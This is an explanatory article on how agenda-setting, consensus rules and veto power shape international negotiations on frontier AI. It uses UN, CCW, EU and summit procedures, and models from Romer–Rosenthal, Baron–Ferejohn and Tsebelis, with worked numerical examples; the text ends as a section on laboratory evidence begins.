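# Agenda-setting and veto power in international negotiations on frontier AI

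## Where are rules for frontier AI negotiated, and how does each forum decide?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so a frontier system from 2023 is ordinary by 2026. A handful of companies build these systems, nearly all of them in the United States and China, but people use them almost everywhere. Governments have therefore begun to negotiate over how companies should test the systems, what limits companies should respect and who should have access. No single body runs these talks, which take place in the United Nations, at a series of AI summits, in the G7 and G20 groups of large economies, in European institutions, and directly between the US and Chinese governments. Each forum has its own way of deciding which text it considers, who must agree to it and whom it binds.

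Few of the texts deal with frontier AI alone. UN General Assembly resolutions tend to cover all civilian AI, often with a focus on economic development. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm, have held expert talks on autonomous weapons since 2014. Those talks concern a narrower technology, but they are the longest-running AI-related negotiation under a strict consensus rule.

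### The parties and their reasons

AI systems cross borders more easily than the laws that govern them. The two ambassadors who chaired the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all member states, wrote in their summary that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone" (quoted in Center on International Cooperation, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, 2026). The parties share this general reason to negotiate, but they want rather different things.

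The United States has the most to lose from a binding agreement and perhaps the least need of one. Chatham House, the London institute for international affairs, argues that Washington has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it can choose to regulate them at home. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, lists the AI principles and declarations that the United States endorsed between 2019 and 2024. It dates the change in policy to 2025, when the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit and told the UN Security Council that it rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In November 2026 President Trump repeated to Asia-Pacific leaders that his government opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence',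 Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

China argues for global rules centred on the United Nations. CSIS reads this partly as strategy, since norms developed by all states together would dilute American influence. But Chatham House points out that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system. A state can therefore support a forum while resisting the inspections that would make its rules enforceable.

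The European Union has a binding law for its own market, the AI Act, but few frontier companies. It long hoped other countries would copy its rules, but Chatham House finds little sign of that in AI. Russia is also far from the technological frontier, and its influence in these talks comes largely from procedure. It holds a permanent seat on the Security Council, can withhold consensus in the CCW, and can submit drafts to the General Assembly like any other member.

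The G77 is a coalition of 134 developing countries that often speaks jointly with China. Its members make up more than two thirds of the UN's 193 states, so they could carry any vote in the General Assembly if they voted together, but they do not always do so. Tony Oweke, who represented the bloc in UN negotiations on AI, attributes its preference for the UN to concerns about legitimacy. Many of these countries, Oweke says in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, want to avoid depending on technology and rules that they had no part in making. According to Chatham House, many of them also need chips, data and computing power from the United States or China, which makes them less eager for strict rules.

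Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states remain the decisive actors in setting agendas and negotiating texts, however many firms and civil society groups attend. Chatham House argues that private companies make the most consequential decisions about AI development. Both claims can be true, because negotiating an agreement is separate from building the systems it covers.

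### Proposing, blocking and taking part

The agenda-setter is the actor who decides which proposal the others may accept, reject or amend. This position gives more influence than the right to propose, which is only the right to put a text before the other participants. Any UN member can submit a proposal to the General Assembly, for example, but the others can then rewrite it. Under the United Nations' *Rules of Procedure* for the Assembly, members vote on amendments before they vote on the proposal, starting with the amendment furthest in substance from the original. The host of an AI summit has a related advantage called convening power, the ability to call a meeting, choose whom to invite and decide what they discuss.

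Blocking a text means keeping the others from adopting it. Political scientists call an actor a veto player if the status quo can't change without that actor's agreement. Taking part in a negotiation doesn't by itself give an actor the power to set the agenda or to block. According to CSIS, when the UN launched its Global Dialogue in September 2025, the United States stayed away while Microsoft and Meta joined the discussion. The two companies could state their views, but they had no vote on the resolution that had created the Dialogue.

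How much these rules matter depends on the no-deal outcome, meaning what happens if the parties reach no agreement. If talks on a frontier AI treaty fail, each government continues to decide whether and how to regulate the companies on its own territory. That outcome is far better for a country with leading AI companies than for one with none, so the country with leading companies has less reason to compromise.

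A body adopts a text by consensus when no participant formally objects, so no vote is held. Unanimity is stricter because it requires every vote to be in favour. Under consensus, a state can let a text pass without supporting it. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and a scientific panel on AI by consensus. The United States did not object, but a month later it denounced global AI governance in the Security Council.

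Some bodies must decide by consensus, while others must only try to reach it. According to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026), the General Assembly instructed the body that became the Conference on Disarmament to work by consensus. It told the Disarmament Commission, which follows the Assembly's own rules, to "make every effort" to reach consensus on matters of substance. The Commission can still vote if that effort fails, so a lone objector has much less bargaining power there.

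Any representative in the Assembly may request a recorded vote, which lists each state's position. A majority can still approve a text that other states openly oppose. In November 2026, the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian draft on AI by 79 votes to 57 over objections from the United States and the European Union, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026).

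A formal veto is a right to block a decision that comes from a body's decision-making procedure. The procedure can give this right to named states, as with the five permanent members of the Security Council, or to every member by requiring consensus. Russia used a consensus veto in the CCW in November 2026, when it refused to accept the word "negotiate" in a final report on autonomous weapons, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

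A de facto veto is the ability to make an agreement worthless or impossible by staying out of it, and it requires no formal right to block. The United States did not stop the creation of the Global Dialogue, but CSIS judges that the US rejection substantially reduced the Dialogue's near-term relevance, because rules without the leading holder of the technology would govern little.

### The forums and their rules

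| Forum | Who may propose | What adoption takes | Who can block | Does the result bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | Any member state | A majority of yes and no votes; two thirds on "important questions"; often consensus in practice | No single state | No, it recommends |
| UN Security Council, substantive decisions | Any Council member | Nine of 15 votes, with no permanent member against | China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, each alone; or any seven members that withhold their votes | Yes, its decisions bind all UN members |
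| UN Security Council, procedural decisions | Any Council member | Nine of 15 votes | No single state; any seven members that withhold their votes | Only the Council's own work |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Expert group for the basic draft; any state party for other texts | Consensus, by practice | Any state party | A protocol binds the states that accept it; reports and declarations do not bind |
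| AI summit series | Host government, after consultation | No standing rule; each government decides whether to endorse | No state can stop the others from endorsing | No |
| G7 and G20 | The country holding the yearly presidency; members negotiate its draft | Consensus | Any member | No |
| Council of Europe (treaties) | Member states, through a drafting committee | Two thirds of votes cast in the Committee of Ministers, including a majority of all members; consensus preferred | No single state | Yes, for states that ratify |
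| European Union (ordinary legislation) | European Commission | A majority in the Parliament, plus 55% of member governments representing 65% of the population | The Parliament, or at least four governments representing more than 35% of the population | Yes, including for foreign companies that sell in the EU |
| US–China talks | Either government | Agreement of both | Either government | No treaty so far; political commitments only |

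Each member of the General Assembly has one vote, but abstentions do not count, so a text can pass with the support of well under half the membership. The Russian draft's 79 votes were about 41% of all UN members and 58% of the yes and no votes. That is enough for an ordinary resolution but would fall short of the two thirds required for "important questions", a category that includes recommendations on international peace and security. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), an account from a Russian state outlet, notes that the draft explicitly leaves out military applications. Whatever the sponsors' motive, the omission makes it harder to argue that the higher threshold should apply when the full Assembly takes up the text.

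The Security Council veto is powerful, but it applies only to matters that are not procedural. Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced on the United Nations' *Voting System* page, requires nine affirmative votes for any decision, and also the "concurring votes" of the permanent members if the matter is not procedural. By long practice, an abstention does not count as a veto. The Charter does not list which matters are procedural, and in the early years the Council sometimes voted on that question first. A permanent member could veto a finding that the matter was procedural and then veto the proposal itself, a manoeuvre diplomats called the double veto.

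Practice has since settled much of this. According to Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* (2024), the Council treats adding an agenda item, convening a meeting and inviting speakers as procedural matters. A permanent member therefore cannot keep AI off the Council's agenda by its own vote. The sponsors of a debate still need nine votes, which can be hard to get. Of 12 proposals that went to a procedural vote between 2014 and early 2020, six failed and four passed with exactly nine. Procedural votes have become more common. *Patterns of Security Council procedural votes since 2000* (Sievers and Daws, 2025) lists 32 up to August 2025, eight of them in 2024.

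The CCW has no such separation in practice. Løvold reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the opening Monday of the November 2026 conference, before delegates reached the substance. Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus Through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) states that consensus in this forum allows a single country to block a proposal.

Rule 34 in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), which is supposed to require consensus, states only that the conference shall take decisions in accordance with Article 8 of the Convention, without using the word "consensus". As Rosert (2021) explains in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, Article 8 requires states to adopt amendments and new protocols in the same manner as the Convention itself, which delegates adopted without a vote in 1980 because they could not agree on how to vote. This became a precedent.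 The parties later affirmed that they had always proceeded by consensus and never decided by vote, in a statement recorded in a UN document from the preparations for the second review conference. But the UN's legal office advised in 1995 that a procedure resulting from a non-decision did not bind the conference in future. Rosert calls each member's power to object a "de-facto veto" because it rests on tradition, but it belongs with the formal vetoes because the objection itself prevents adoption.

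The same 2006 rules also gave an advantage to the governmental expert group, whose drafts formed the "basic proposals" for the conference. Other states had to introduce their texts separately, normally in writing by the day before discussion. If an expert group works by consensus, an objector can therefore influence the draft long before the conference sees it.

The G7, the G20 and the AI summits have no founding treaty and no voting rules. A G7 or G20 communiqué needs every member's assent, so a reluctant government can hold out for weaker wording. At an AI summit, the host circulates a declaration and each government chooses whether to sign, so the American refusal in Paris did not prevent other countries from signing. In the US–China talks, either side can veto anything. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the two governments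 agreed in September 2026 to open a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The US Treasury Secretary later described it as a place to exchange testing methods and warn each other of serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

None of these forums allows a majority to bind the United States or China as a state against its will. The General Assembly can outvote them, but it can only make recommendations. The Security Council can bind every UN member, but both countries hold a veto there. A Council of Europe treaty binds only the states that ratify it. EU law comes closest because it applies to American and Chinese companies that want European customers, though a company can in principle avoid it by giving up that market.

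Russia's experience in November 2026 suggests that the rules still matter. Within about a week, it kept treaty negotiations out of a text in Geneva, where decisions require consensus, despite broad support for them, and won approval for its own draft in New York, where a majority is enough, against Western opposition. If the two forums had swapped rules, it might well have lost both times. Yet neither result obliges any developer of frontier AI to change what it builds. It is therefore unclear whether procedure changes what states agree to and what they do afterwards, or only reflects a power over companies, chips and markets that would have settled the matter under any rules.

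## How does the power to propose shape the outcome?

A government that writes the only text under negotiation can often get a result that most of the others would not have chosen, even though they are free to reject it. How far the result can move from what they would have chosen depends mainly on what they would face without a deal. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) explained why in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. They had in mind American school boards and similar local bodies, which put a budget to voters who can approve or reject it but cannot rewrite it.

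Economists usually assumed that majority voting would produce the outcome favoured by the median voter, with as many others wanting more as wanting less. That is plausible if rival proposals keep coming until one beats all the rest. A school board faces no rival proposals, so voters who dislike its budget cannot choose a better one.

### One offer on a single issue

In the model, every possible proposal is a point on one line, which might measure the amount of spending or the strictness of a rule. Each voter has a favourite point and likes a proposal less the further it is from that point. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. An agenda-setter who knows what the voters want makes one offer. If enough of them approve, the offer takes effect. Otherwise they get the no-deal outcome, which the setter cannot change. The voters therefore compare the offer only with the no-deal outcome.

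The setter has to win over the pivot, whose vote turns a losing proposal into a winning one. Suppose governments are negotiating how strict AI rules should be, on a scale from 0 (no binding rules) to 100 (strict rules). The pivot prefers 40 and the setter prefers 70. For simplicity, assume the pivot accepts any offer that is no farther from 40 than the no-deal outcome.

| No-deal outcome | Offers the pivot would accept | Result |
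|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 to 70 | 70 |
| 30 | 30 to 50 | 50 |
| 45 | 35 to 45 | 45 (no change) |

If the no-deal outcome is 10, it is 30 points below the pivot's favourite of 40, so the pivot will accept anything up to 30 points above 40. The setter therefore proposes 70, its own favourite. If the no-deal outcome is 30, the pivot will accept nothing above 50, so the setter proposes 50. If it is 45, the pivot will accept only texts between 35 and 45. The setter likes 45 best of these, so it leaves things as they are. For any no-deal outcome *q* below 40, the result is 80 − *q* or 70, whichever is lower.

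The setter therefore gets more when the no-deal outcome is worse. In the first two rows, the pivot gains nothing from the agreement, because it ends up exactly as far from 40 as it would have been without one. The last row shows that the setter can also keep a subject off the agenda. A majority prefers 40 to 45 and would vote for it, but only the setter can propose it.

In negotiations on frontier AI, a country without AI companies has more to lose if the talks fail than a country with the leading companies, so it would accept a text further from its own preference.

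In the 1970s, the US Congress considered a reform whose supporters wanted to cut waste by reviewing every federal programme from zero at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal used the same logic to warn that this could increase spending on programmes that a majority was unwilling to lose, because Congress could be made to choose between the agency's proposal and no programme at all. Similarly, a treaty that expires unless its members renew it would give more power to whoever drafts the renewal than a treaty that continues by default.

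It can also be hard to know who the pivot is. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that asks three voters to pay for a new bridge. The pivot changes several times as the quality of the old bridge varies, and it isn't always the voter with middling tastes. When the old bridge is bad enough, a department that wants to spend as much as possible can win approval for a bridge so expensive that all three voters would have preferred a cheaper one. A setter with a favourite point would not go past it, which is why a no-deal outcome of 0 on the AI scale still produces 70 rather than 80.

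One proposed test of the model uses school budgets in Oregon. A school district there could raise a certain amount of tax without asking its voters, and the law tied that amount to what the district had spent in 1916. For some districts, the amount was almost nothing. If the model is right, those districts should have larger school budgets than otherwise similar districts that could raise much more without a vote, because their voters had more to lose by rejecting a budget. If the median voter simply gets what he or she wants, the amount spent in 1916 should make no difference.

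### Several issues at once

An AI agreement would probably cover several issues, so the order of votes would matter. In a simple example, a text has two provisions, each on a scale from 0 to 100. One sets how strictly companies must test their systems, and the other sets how much access poorer countries get to AI systems and computing power. Three states vote by majority, and each prefers whichever text is closer to its own favourite combination. The table gives these distances, so a smaller number is better.

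| | Text 1: testing 50, access 40 | Text 2: testing 80, access 55 | Text 3: testing 15, access 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A (wants 20, 20) | 36 | 69 | 65 |
| State B (wants 80, 20) | 36 | 35 | 92 |
| State C (wants 50, 80) | 40 | 39 | 35 |

Text 2 beats Text 1 with the votes of states B and C. Text 3 then beats Text 2 with the votes of A and C. But Text 1 beats Text 3, because A and B both strongly prefer it. A chair who wants Text 3 can put Text 1 against Text 2, then the winner against Text 3, and close the meeting. A and B would then be much worse off than under Text 1, although a majority approved every step.

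*Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) showed that such cycles are normal once there is more than one dimension. They disappear only if the voters' favourite points are arranged in an unusually symmetrical way. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences. From almost any starting point, a series of majority votes can lead to almost any other. McKelvey noted that this includes outcomes that are Pareto dominated, meaning that some alternative would make at least one voter better off and none worse off.

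The example assumes that states vote for the closer text each time without looking ahead. State B might do better by looking ahead. If it sees that a win for Text 2 will lead to Text 3, it can vote for Text 1 in the opening round even though it slightly prefers Text 2. Text 1 then survives. But a chair who expects this can choose a different order, and in this example can still get any of the three texts adopted.

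The theorem shows that a path to an extreme outcome exists, but to follow it a chair would need to know everyone's preferences precisely and keep control through a long series of odd-looking votes. Feld, Grofman and Miller studied the geometry of these votes and found that moving a group towards the centre of its members' preferences is much easier than moving it away. They conclude that any plausible sequence of proposals will probably end somewhere in the central area. Still, some evidence suggests that agendas matter in ordinary committees. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), a study from the California Institute of Technology, concluded that controlling the agenda alone can be enough to control a group's decision, though only within a range of circumstances whose limits were still unknown.

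Institutions can also break the cycle. Shepsle (1979) replied to McKelvey in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* by considering what happens if a body votes on one dimension at a time. In the example, the three states want testing levels of 20, 50 and 80, so the middle position of 50 wins. They want access levels of 20, 20 and 80, so 20 wins. The result is (50, 20), whichever provision comes up first. States A and C would both prefer a package at (40, 40), but under this procedure no one can propose changing both provisions at once. Stability in this case comes from the rules, and whoever writes them has some influence over the outcome.

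McKelvey's result also depends on majority voting. If every participant must consent to each step, a state that would lose from a step can refuse it. Most forums that discuss frontier AI work by consensus, so they are more likely to deadlock than to cycle from one proposal to another.

### Dividing a gain when anyone may propose

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the agenda setter holds the position permanently and makes a single offer. In many bodies, a rejected proposal is followed by another, often from someone else. David Baron and John Ferejohn published a model of this in 1989 that became the standard account of bargaining in legislatures.

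The members of a group have to divide one unit of some benefit. A random draw, in which everyone has the same chance, decides who proposes a division. The members vote on it straight away, without amendments. If it passes, the game ends. If it fails, they draw a new proposer, and the benefit may have shrunk in the meantime. When *n* members take part, *k* votes are necessary including the proposer's own, and a fraction δ of the benefit survives each delay, the proposer keeps:

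proposer's share = 1 − δ(*k* − 1)/*n*

The formula follows from what members can expect if a proposal is rejected. All members have the same prospects in the next draw, so each can expect an equal share of what remains, or δ/*n*. A member will therefore vote for any offer of at least δ/*n*. The proposer gives that amount to exactly *k* − 1 others, gives nothing to the rest, and keeps what is left.

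With five players and no discounting (δ = 1), the proposer must offer a player 0.2 of the total to win their vote. Under majority rule, the proposer needs two other votes and keeps 0.6. If the group requires four votes, the proposer needs three others and keeps 0.4. Under unanimity, the proposer needs all four other votes and keeps 0.2, the same as everyone else. The proposer's advantage under majority rule comes entirely from being able to leave two players out.

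When a body decides by majority vote, the drafter can reward a coalition and ignore the other members, but when it needs everyone's agreement, the drafter has to offer each participant at least as much as that participant could expect from continuing to negotiate. This comparison works best for things that states can divide, such as funding or seats on an expert panel. It is less useful for a safety rule, which may help or annoy every state at once.

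The formula also depends on Baron and Ferejohn's assumption that players ignore how others behaved in earlier rounds. Without it, almost any division can be an equilibrium of this game if players are patient, as Baranski and Morton (2020) point out in *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining*. Diplomats generally do take earlier behavior into account, and so do students in laboratory experiments.

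### What happens in the laboratory

Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002), in *Bargaining in Legislatures*, tested the model on students from two universities in Pittsburgh. Groups of five divided $25 by majority vote, usually 15 times in a row. Each member wrote down a proposal, and a die roll determined which one the group voted on. After each failed round, the sum shrank by a fifth.

In half the sessions, the group voted on the proposal at once (a closed rule). In the other half, a second roll of the die picked another member, who could either send the proposal to a vote or offer an amendment (an open rule). If there was an amendment, the group chose between it and the original, and the winner went into the next round, with less money to share. The open rule should weaken the proposer, because anyone who gets nothing will try to change the text.

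| | Closed rule, predicted | Closed rule, observed | Open rule, predicted | Open rule, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's share | $17.00 | $8.30 | $13.00 | $6.21 |
| Best-paid other member | $4.00 | $6.62 | $6.00 | $5.47 |
| Accepted in the first round | 100% | 96% | 50% | 75% |

The observed shares are averages over the proposals that passed. Proposers got more than the others under both rules, and their share was larger under the closed rule, which barred amendments. But compared with an equal split of $5 each, they gained $3.30 under the closed rule and $1.21 under the open rule, less than the gains of $12 and $8 predicted by the model.

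The voters were the main obstacle. Under the closed rule, they rejected all 66 offers below $4 and accepted 113 of the 118 offers of $5 or more. They seem to have treated a fifth of the money as the least they deserved. They cared much less about fairness to others. With practice, most proposers under the closed rule gave two members almost nothing, and the members who got a decent share still voted for the proposal.

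Frechette and colleagues ran a second experiment to see whether more practice would bring people closer to the prediction. They extended the sessions to 25 votes and added a graduate student who followed a computer's instructions to make greedier proposals. The other players knew that one of them was following a computer, but not who it was or what the instructions were. By the last three votes, proposers were asking for $12.05 on average, compared with $9.22 at the end of the first experiment. When the graduate student asked for roughly the predicted $17, however, the intended partners all refused. A division of $15, $5 and $5 passed all three times the graduate student proposed it, but none of the other players ever tried it, so they were apparently more cautious than they needed to be.

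Baranski and Morton collected data from all published majority-rule experiments on the model up to 2018 and analysed those in which players had equal bargaining power. In groups of five with no discounting, proposers in the later games asked for an average share of 0.40, compared with a predicted 0.60. In groups of three, they asked for 0.52 rather than 0.67. About 62 percent of all proposals gave a share only to the minimum number of members needed to pass. The working paper found "little support" for the formula as a prediction of the proposer's share, partly because that share hardly changed with the cost of delay. The published version, Baranski and Morton (2021), is more favourable and calls the outcomes "qualitatively in line" with the theory. Both descriptions are fair, since the model correctly predicts that proposers gain an advantage but overstates its size.

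Proposers took more in experiments where players could send each other messages. In groups of three, the proposer's share rose to 0.61, close to the predicted share. Transcripts from two of the experiments help explain this: proposers played the voters off against each other, and some voters asked the proposer to exclude somebody else. Diplomats talk constantly, so experiments in which players cannot communicate may underestimate what a skilled drafter can achieve.

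On the other hand, players punished proposers whose offers had failed. In groups of three, a new proposer offered the failed one only 17 percent of the money, about 15 percentage points less than they offered the remaining member. A proposer who expects this has a good reason to be generous from the start. Governments meet repeatedly in the same forums, which should make them even more careful.

The experiments in Baranski and Morton's survey also support the lesson about the no-deal outcome. In one of them, by Luis Miller, Maria Montero and Christoph Vanberg, the three members of each group would receive different payments if bargaining broke down. Members with higher breakdown payments were less likely to vote yes. When the group needed unanimity, proposers offered them more. When a majority was enough, proposers more often formed coalitions with the members who had the lowest breakdown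 payments, because smaller offers would win their votes.

All of this evidence comes from people dividing small sums of money under fixed rules. A foreign ministry has more at stake and better advice, but it answers to a public that may care about an insulting offer even more than a student does.

### Chairs in real negotiations

International conferences seldom give one state an exclusive right to propose, but they do appoint a chair, who manages the meeting and often prepares the draft. In *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, Tallberg (2006) asks why governments, which guard their authority closely, agree to give one participant such a position.

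Tallberg argues that talks among many states tend to fail without a chair to lead them. When everyone can make proposals on every issue, the agenda becomes overcrowded or unstable, and Tallberg cites McKelvey's work as the extreme case. States also have tactical reasons to hide what they would accept, so two governments can walk away from an agreement that both would have preferred to no deal. A chair can reduce both problems by deciding what the meeting discusses and brokering between the parties.

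The same powers let the chair influence what the parties agree to. According to Tallberg, chairs can typically decide the order, frequency and method of negotiation, who speaks, how voting works, and how to summarise the results. They also know more than the other participants about what each side would accept. If several texts could pass, a chair with this knowledge can steer the talks towards the one that suits its own government. The chair is then much like Romer and Rosenthal's setter, except that it has to persuade the others to treat its draft as the final offer.

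Tallberg tested the theory mainly on the European Union, where governments took turns to hold the presidency and chair negotiations among the member states. He examined Germany's chairing of one set of negotiations and France's chairing of the 2000 talks on treaty reform. In both cases, he argues, the presidency helped to secure an agreement and gave the government in the chair a chance to shape who gained from the agreement. In his book *Leadership and Negotiation in the European Union* (2006), he draws the same conclusion from a wider range of EU cases. He also acknowledges that the EU may be unique, and compares it with trade talks, European security negotiations and UN environmental conferences.

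The comparison is useful, but case studies like this cannot easily separate the influence of the chair from the influence of the country holding it. Germany and France would have carried weight in those negotiations even without the chair. Better evidence would come from the same state negotiating the same issue with and without the chair, but such cases are rare.

Studies of the United Nations find a more limited power. *The Chair in the UN Context* (Blavoukos and Bourantonis 2005) examines three cases from the Security Council and UN working groups, chosen because the chair had been especially influential. It concludes that a chair can have a large effect on the outcome, sometimes by exploiting gaps in its formal mandate, but only when its initiatives have enough political power behind them. Later work by Blavoukos and Bourantonis on four UN cases adds that the chair's resources and the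 body's decision rules also limit what the chair can do. If everyone's consent is required, even a chair who manages the agenda skillfully has to find a text that the most reluctant member can accept.

### Amendments and exits

A serious objection to applying any of this to international talks is that the setter's power in the Romer–Rosenthal model depends on "barriers to entry", which prevent anyone else from proposing an alternative. In the UN General Assembly, members can amend a text before they vote on it. If the pivot on the AI scale is the median member, somebody can propose replacing 70 with 40, and a majority will agree. The result is then 40 whether the no-deal outcome is 10, 30 or 45, so the setter loses its entire advantage.

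In practice, open amendment probably removes much of the proposer's advantage, but not all of it. Students who proposed under the open rule in Pittsburgh still came out ahead, though only by $1.21. An amendment takes time to write and needs support to pass, and a government that reopens a settled draft risks being blamed for the delay. Procedure can make amending harder, as the 2006 rules of the conventional weapons conference did by favouring the expert group's draft. Negotiators also often work from a single text to keep the talks manageable, and most of that text will survive because nobody has time to contest all of it.

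Competition between forums has a similar effect. A government that dislikes the draft in one forum can support a rival draft in another, as it can with AI at the UN, the summits and the G7. At the end of their paper, Romer and Rosenthal raised the general question of whether competition to be the setter returns the outcome to the median or leaves the winner with some of the monopoly power, but they did not answer it. The answer probably depends on how hard it is to set up an alternative, and the states that can most easily host a summit or launch a new forum are already powerful.

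States' freedom to walk out is a bigger problem for the model. Voters in a school district have to pay a tax even if they voted against it, but a state that loses a vote on a treaty can decline to join. The setter may therefore need more than the pivot's vote. Suppose one state with leading AI companies would like rules at 20 and the no-deal outcome is 10. It will accept anything up to 30 and stay out of anything stricter. The pivot would still vote for 70, so the setter can either get strict rules that don't apply to those companies or offer 30 and get weak rules that do.

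## How does the power to block shape the outcome?

Any government can stay out of an AI treaty, but one with a veto can also stop the others from signing it, so whoever writes the text has to satisfy that government. The standard account of how this affects outcomes is veto-player theory. Tsebelis (1995) developed it in *Decision Making in Political Systems* to compare national governments, and later expanded it into a book, *Veto Players* (2002). A new law in Greece needs only the consent of parliament, while one in the United States usually needs the House, the Senate and the president. Tsebelis found that the difficulty of changing policy depends less on the number of such veto players than on how far apart their positions are.

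### Win set and core

The win set contains every proposal that would pass because enough participants prefer it to the no-deal outcome. Tsebelis uses its size to measure how open a system is to change. If the win set is large, negotiators have many possible texts, and at least one will probably satisfy their other constraints. If it is small, they can make only small changes, which may not be worth negotiating. The core contains the outcomes that no group with the power to change them would agree to change. When the no-deal outcome is in the core, the win set is empty and the talks cannot produce anything new.

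Suppose three states are negotiating on the same 0–100 scale of AI rules as before. Their favourite points are 20, 50 and 80, and each accepts any text that is no farther from its favourite than the no-deal outcome is. If all three must consent and the no-deal outcome is 40, they cannot agree on any change, because the state at 20 rejects anything stricter and the other two reject anything laxer. They are also stuck if the no-deal outcome is any other point from 20 to 80, so that range is the core.

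If the no-deal outcome is 10, all three states want stricter rules. But the state at 20 is only 10 points from the no-deal outcome, so it would block anything above 30, even if the state at 80 writes the text. Under majority rule, the state at 80 can pass rules at 80 because it needs only one other vote, and the state at 50 prefers 80, which is 30 points too strict for it, to 10, which is 40 points too lax.

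| No-deal outcome and rule | Result if the state at 20 proposes | Result if the state at 50 proposes | Result if the state at 80 proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, majority | 20 | 50 | 80 |
| 10, unanimity | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| 40, majority | 40 (no change) | 50 | 60 |
| 40, unanimity | 40 (no change) | 40 (no change) | 40 (no change) |

With a no-deal outcome of 10, the choice of proposer can shift the result by 60 points under majority rule but by only 10 under unanimity. With a no-deal outcome of 40, it can shift the result by 20 points under majority rule and not at all under unanimity. Veto rights therefore take away most of the agenda-setter's power, but they don't guarantee a good result for the state that uses them. The state at 20 is as far from a deal at 30 as it was from the no-deal outcome of 10, so it has protected itself from a loss without gaining anything.

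A proposer who knows all this will offer 30 straight away, and nobody will cast a veto. This makes the historical record hard to interpret. If a forum has few vetoes, the right to block may hardly matter there, or everybody may be writing drafts with it in mind.

The veto is also weaker when failed talks would leave its holder worse off. If the no-deal outcome were 0 instead of 10, the state at 20 would accept anything up to 40. Tsebelis mostly uses the term "status quo" but notes that "default solution" would be better, because failed talks can leave the parties worse off than before.

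### Why distance matters more than numbers

Adding a veto player can shrink the win set but never enlarge it, because any text four states accept is also acceptable to any three of them. Greater distance between veto players can also shrink it. Suppose only the states at 20 and 50 have vetoes, and the no-deal outcome is 60. Both want laxer rules than that and can agree on anything from 40 to 60. If the state at 80 has a veto instead of the state at 50, the two veto players can't agree on any change, because 60 lies between their positions.

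Some vetoes therefore make no difference. Tsebelis calls this the absorption rule in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000). A new veto player doesn't change the win set if its position lies inside the core of the existing ones. In the example, the state at 50 could lose its veto, or a hundred more states between 20 and 80 could gain one, without affecting any of the unanimity results. But one new veto player at 15 would lower the strictest possible agreement from 30 to 20.

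The number of members in a consensus forum is a poor guide to how hard it is to reach agreement there. A body of 190 states with moderate views could agree more easily than a body of three with one outlier, although large bodies are more likely to have an outlier.

The rule holds for any number of issues, and Tsebelis proves it by contradiction. Suppose all the existing veto players prefer some text to the no-deal outcome and the newcomer does not. The existing players must then all be on the text's side of the line of points equally far from the text and the no-deal outcome, and the newcomer must be on the other side. The newcomer therefore cannot lie between the existing players, which contradicts the assumption that it is inside their core.

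When talks cover several issues, however, a state can hold a middling position on each one and still make agreement harder. Suppose one veto player wants testing and access for poorer countries set at (20, 20), and another wants (80, 80). The no-deal outcome is (20, 80), with lax testing and generous access, and both would prefer a compromise at (50, 50). A third state that wants (30, 75) lies between them on both issues, yet it would block the compromise because the no-deal outcome is closer to what it wants. AI talks usually cover several issues, so fewer states' vetoes will be redundant than a single scale suggests.

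Many veto players are groups, such as parliaments. A group that decides by majority can be easier to move than an individual with the same central position, because different majorities inside it may support different texts. Tsebelis measures disagreement within a group by the radius *r* of its "yolk", a small circle around the centre of the members' favourite points. If the centre is at distance *d* from the no-deal outcome, the group may approve texts up to *d* + 2*r* from the centre, whereas an individual there would approve texts only up to *d* away. If the group needs unanimity, each member becomes a veto player.

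Tsebelis uses the European Community of the 1980s as an example of what happens when governments give up their vetoes. A political understanding called the Luxembourg compromise had made unanimity the norm in the Council of Ministers, where governments vote on European laws. The Single European Act, in force from 1987, introduced qualified majority voting. Hundreds of laws followed, and Europe completed its single market within five years. That fits the theory, but the governments accepted the new voting rule largely because they wanted a single market, so the rule does not fully explain the result.

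The win set, meaning the proposals that can pass, shrinks as the voting threshold rises from a simple majority to unanimity, and may be empty. Absences can have the same effect if a rule sets the threshold as a share of all members, not just those present. When a body needs the support of half its members and a third of them are missing, three quarters of those present have to vote yes. Abstentions work similarly in the Security Council, which requires nine votes in favour. If three members abstain, nine of the other twelve must vote yes.

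### Vetoes in the laboratory

Veto-player theory identifies which agreements are possible, but is little help in predicting whether negotiators will find them or how long that will take. Experiments on committees suggest that vetoes cause delay even when an agreement would benefit everybody.

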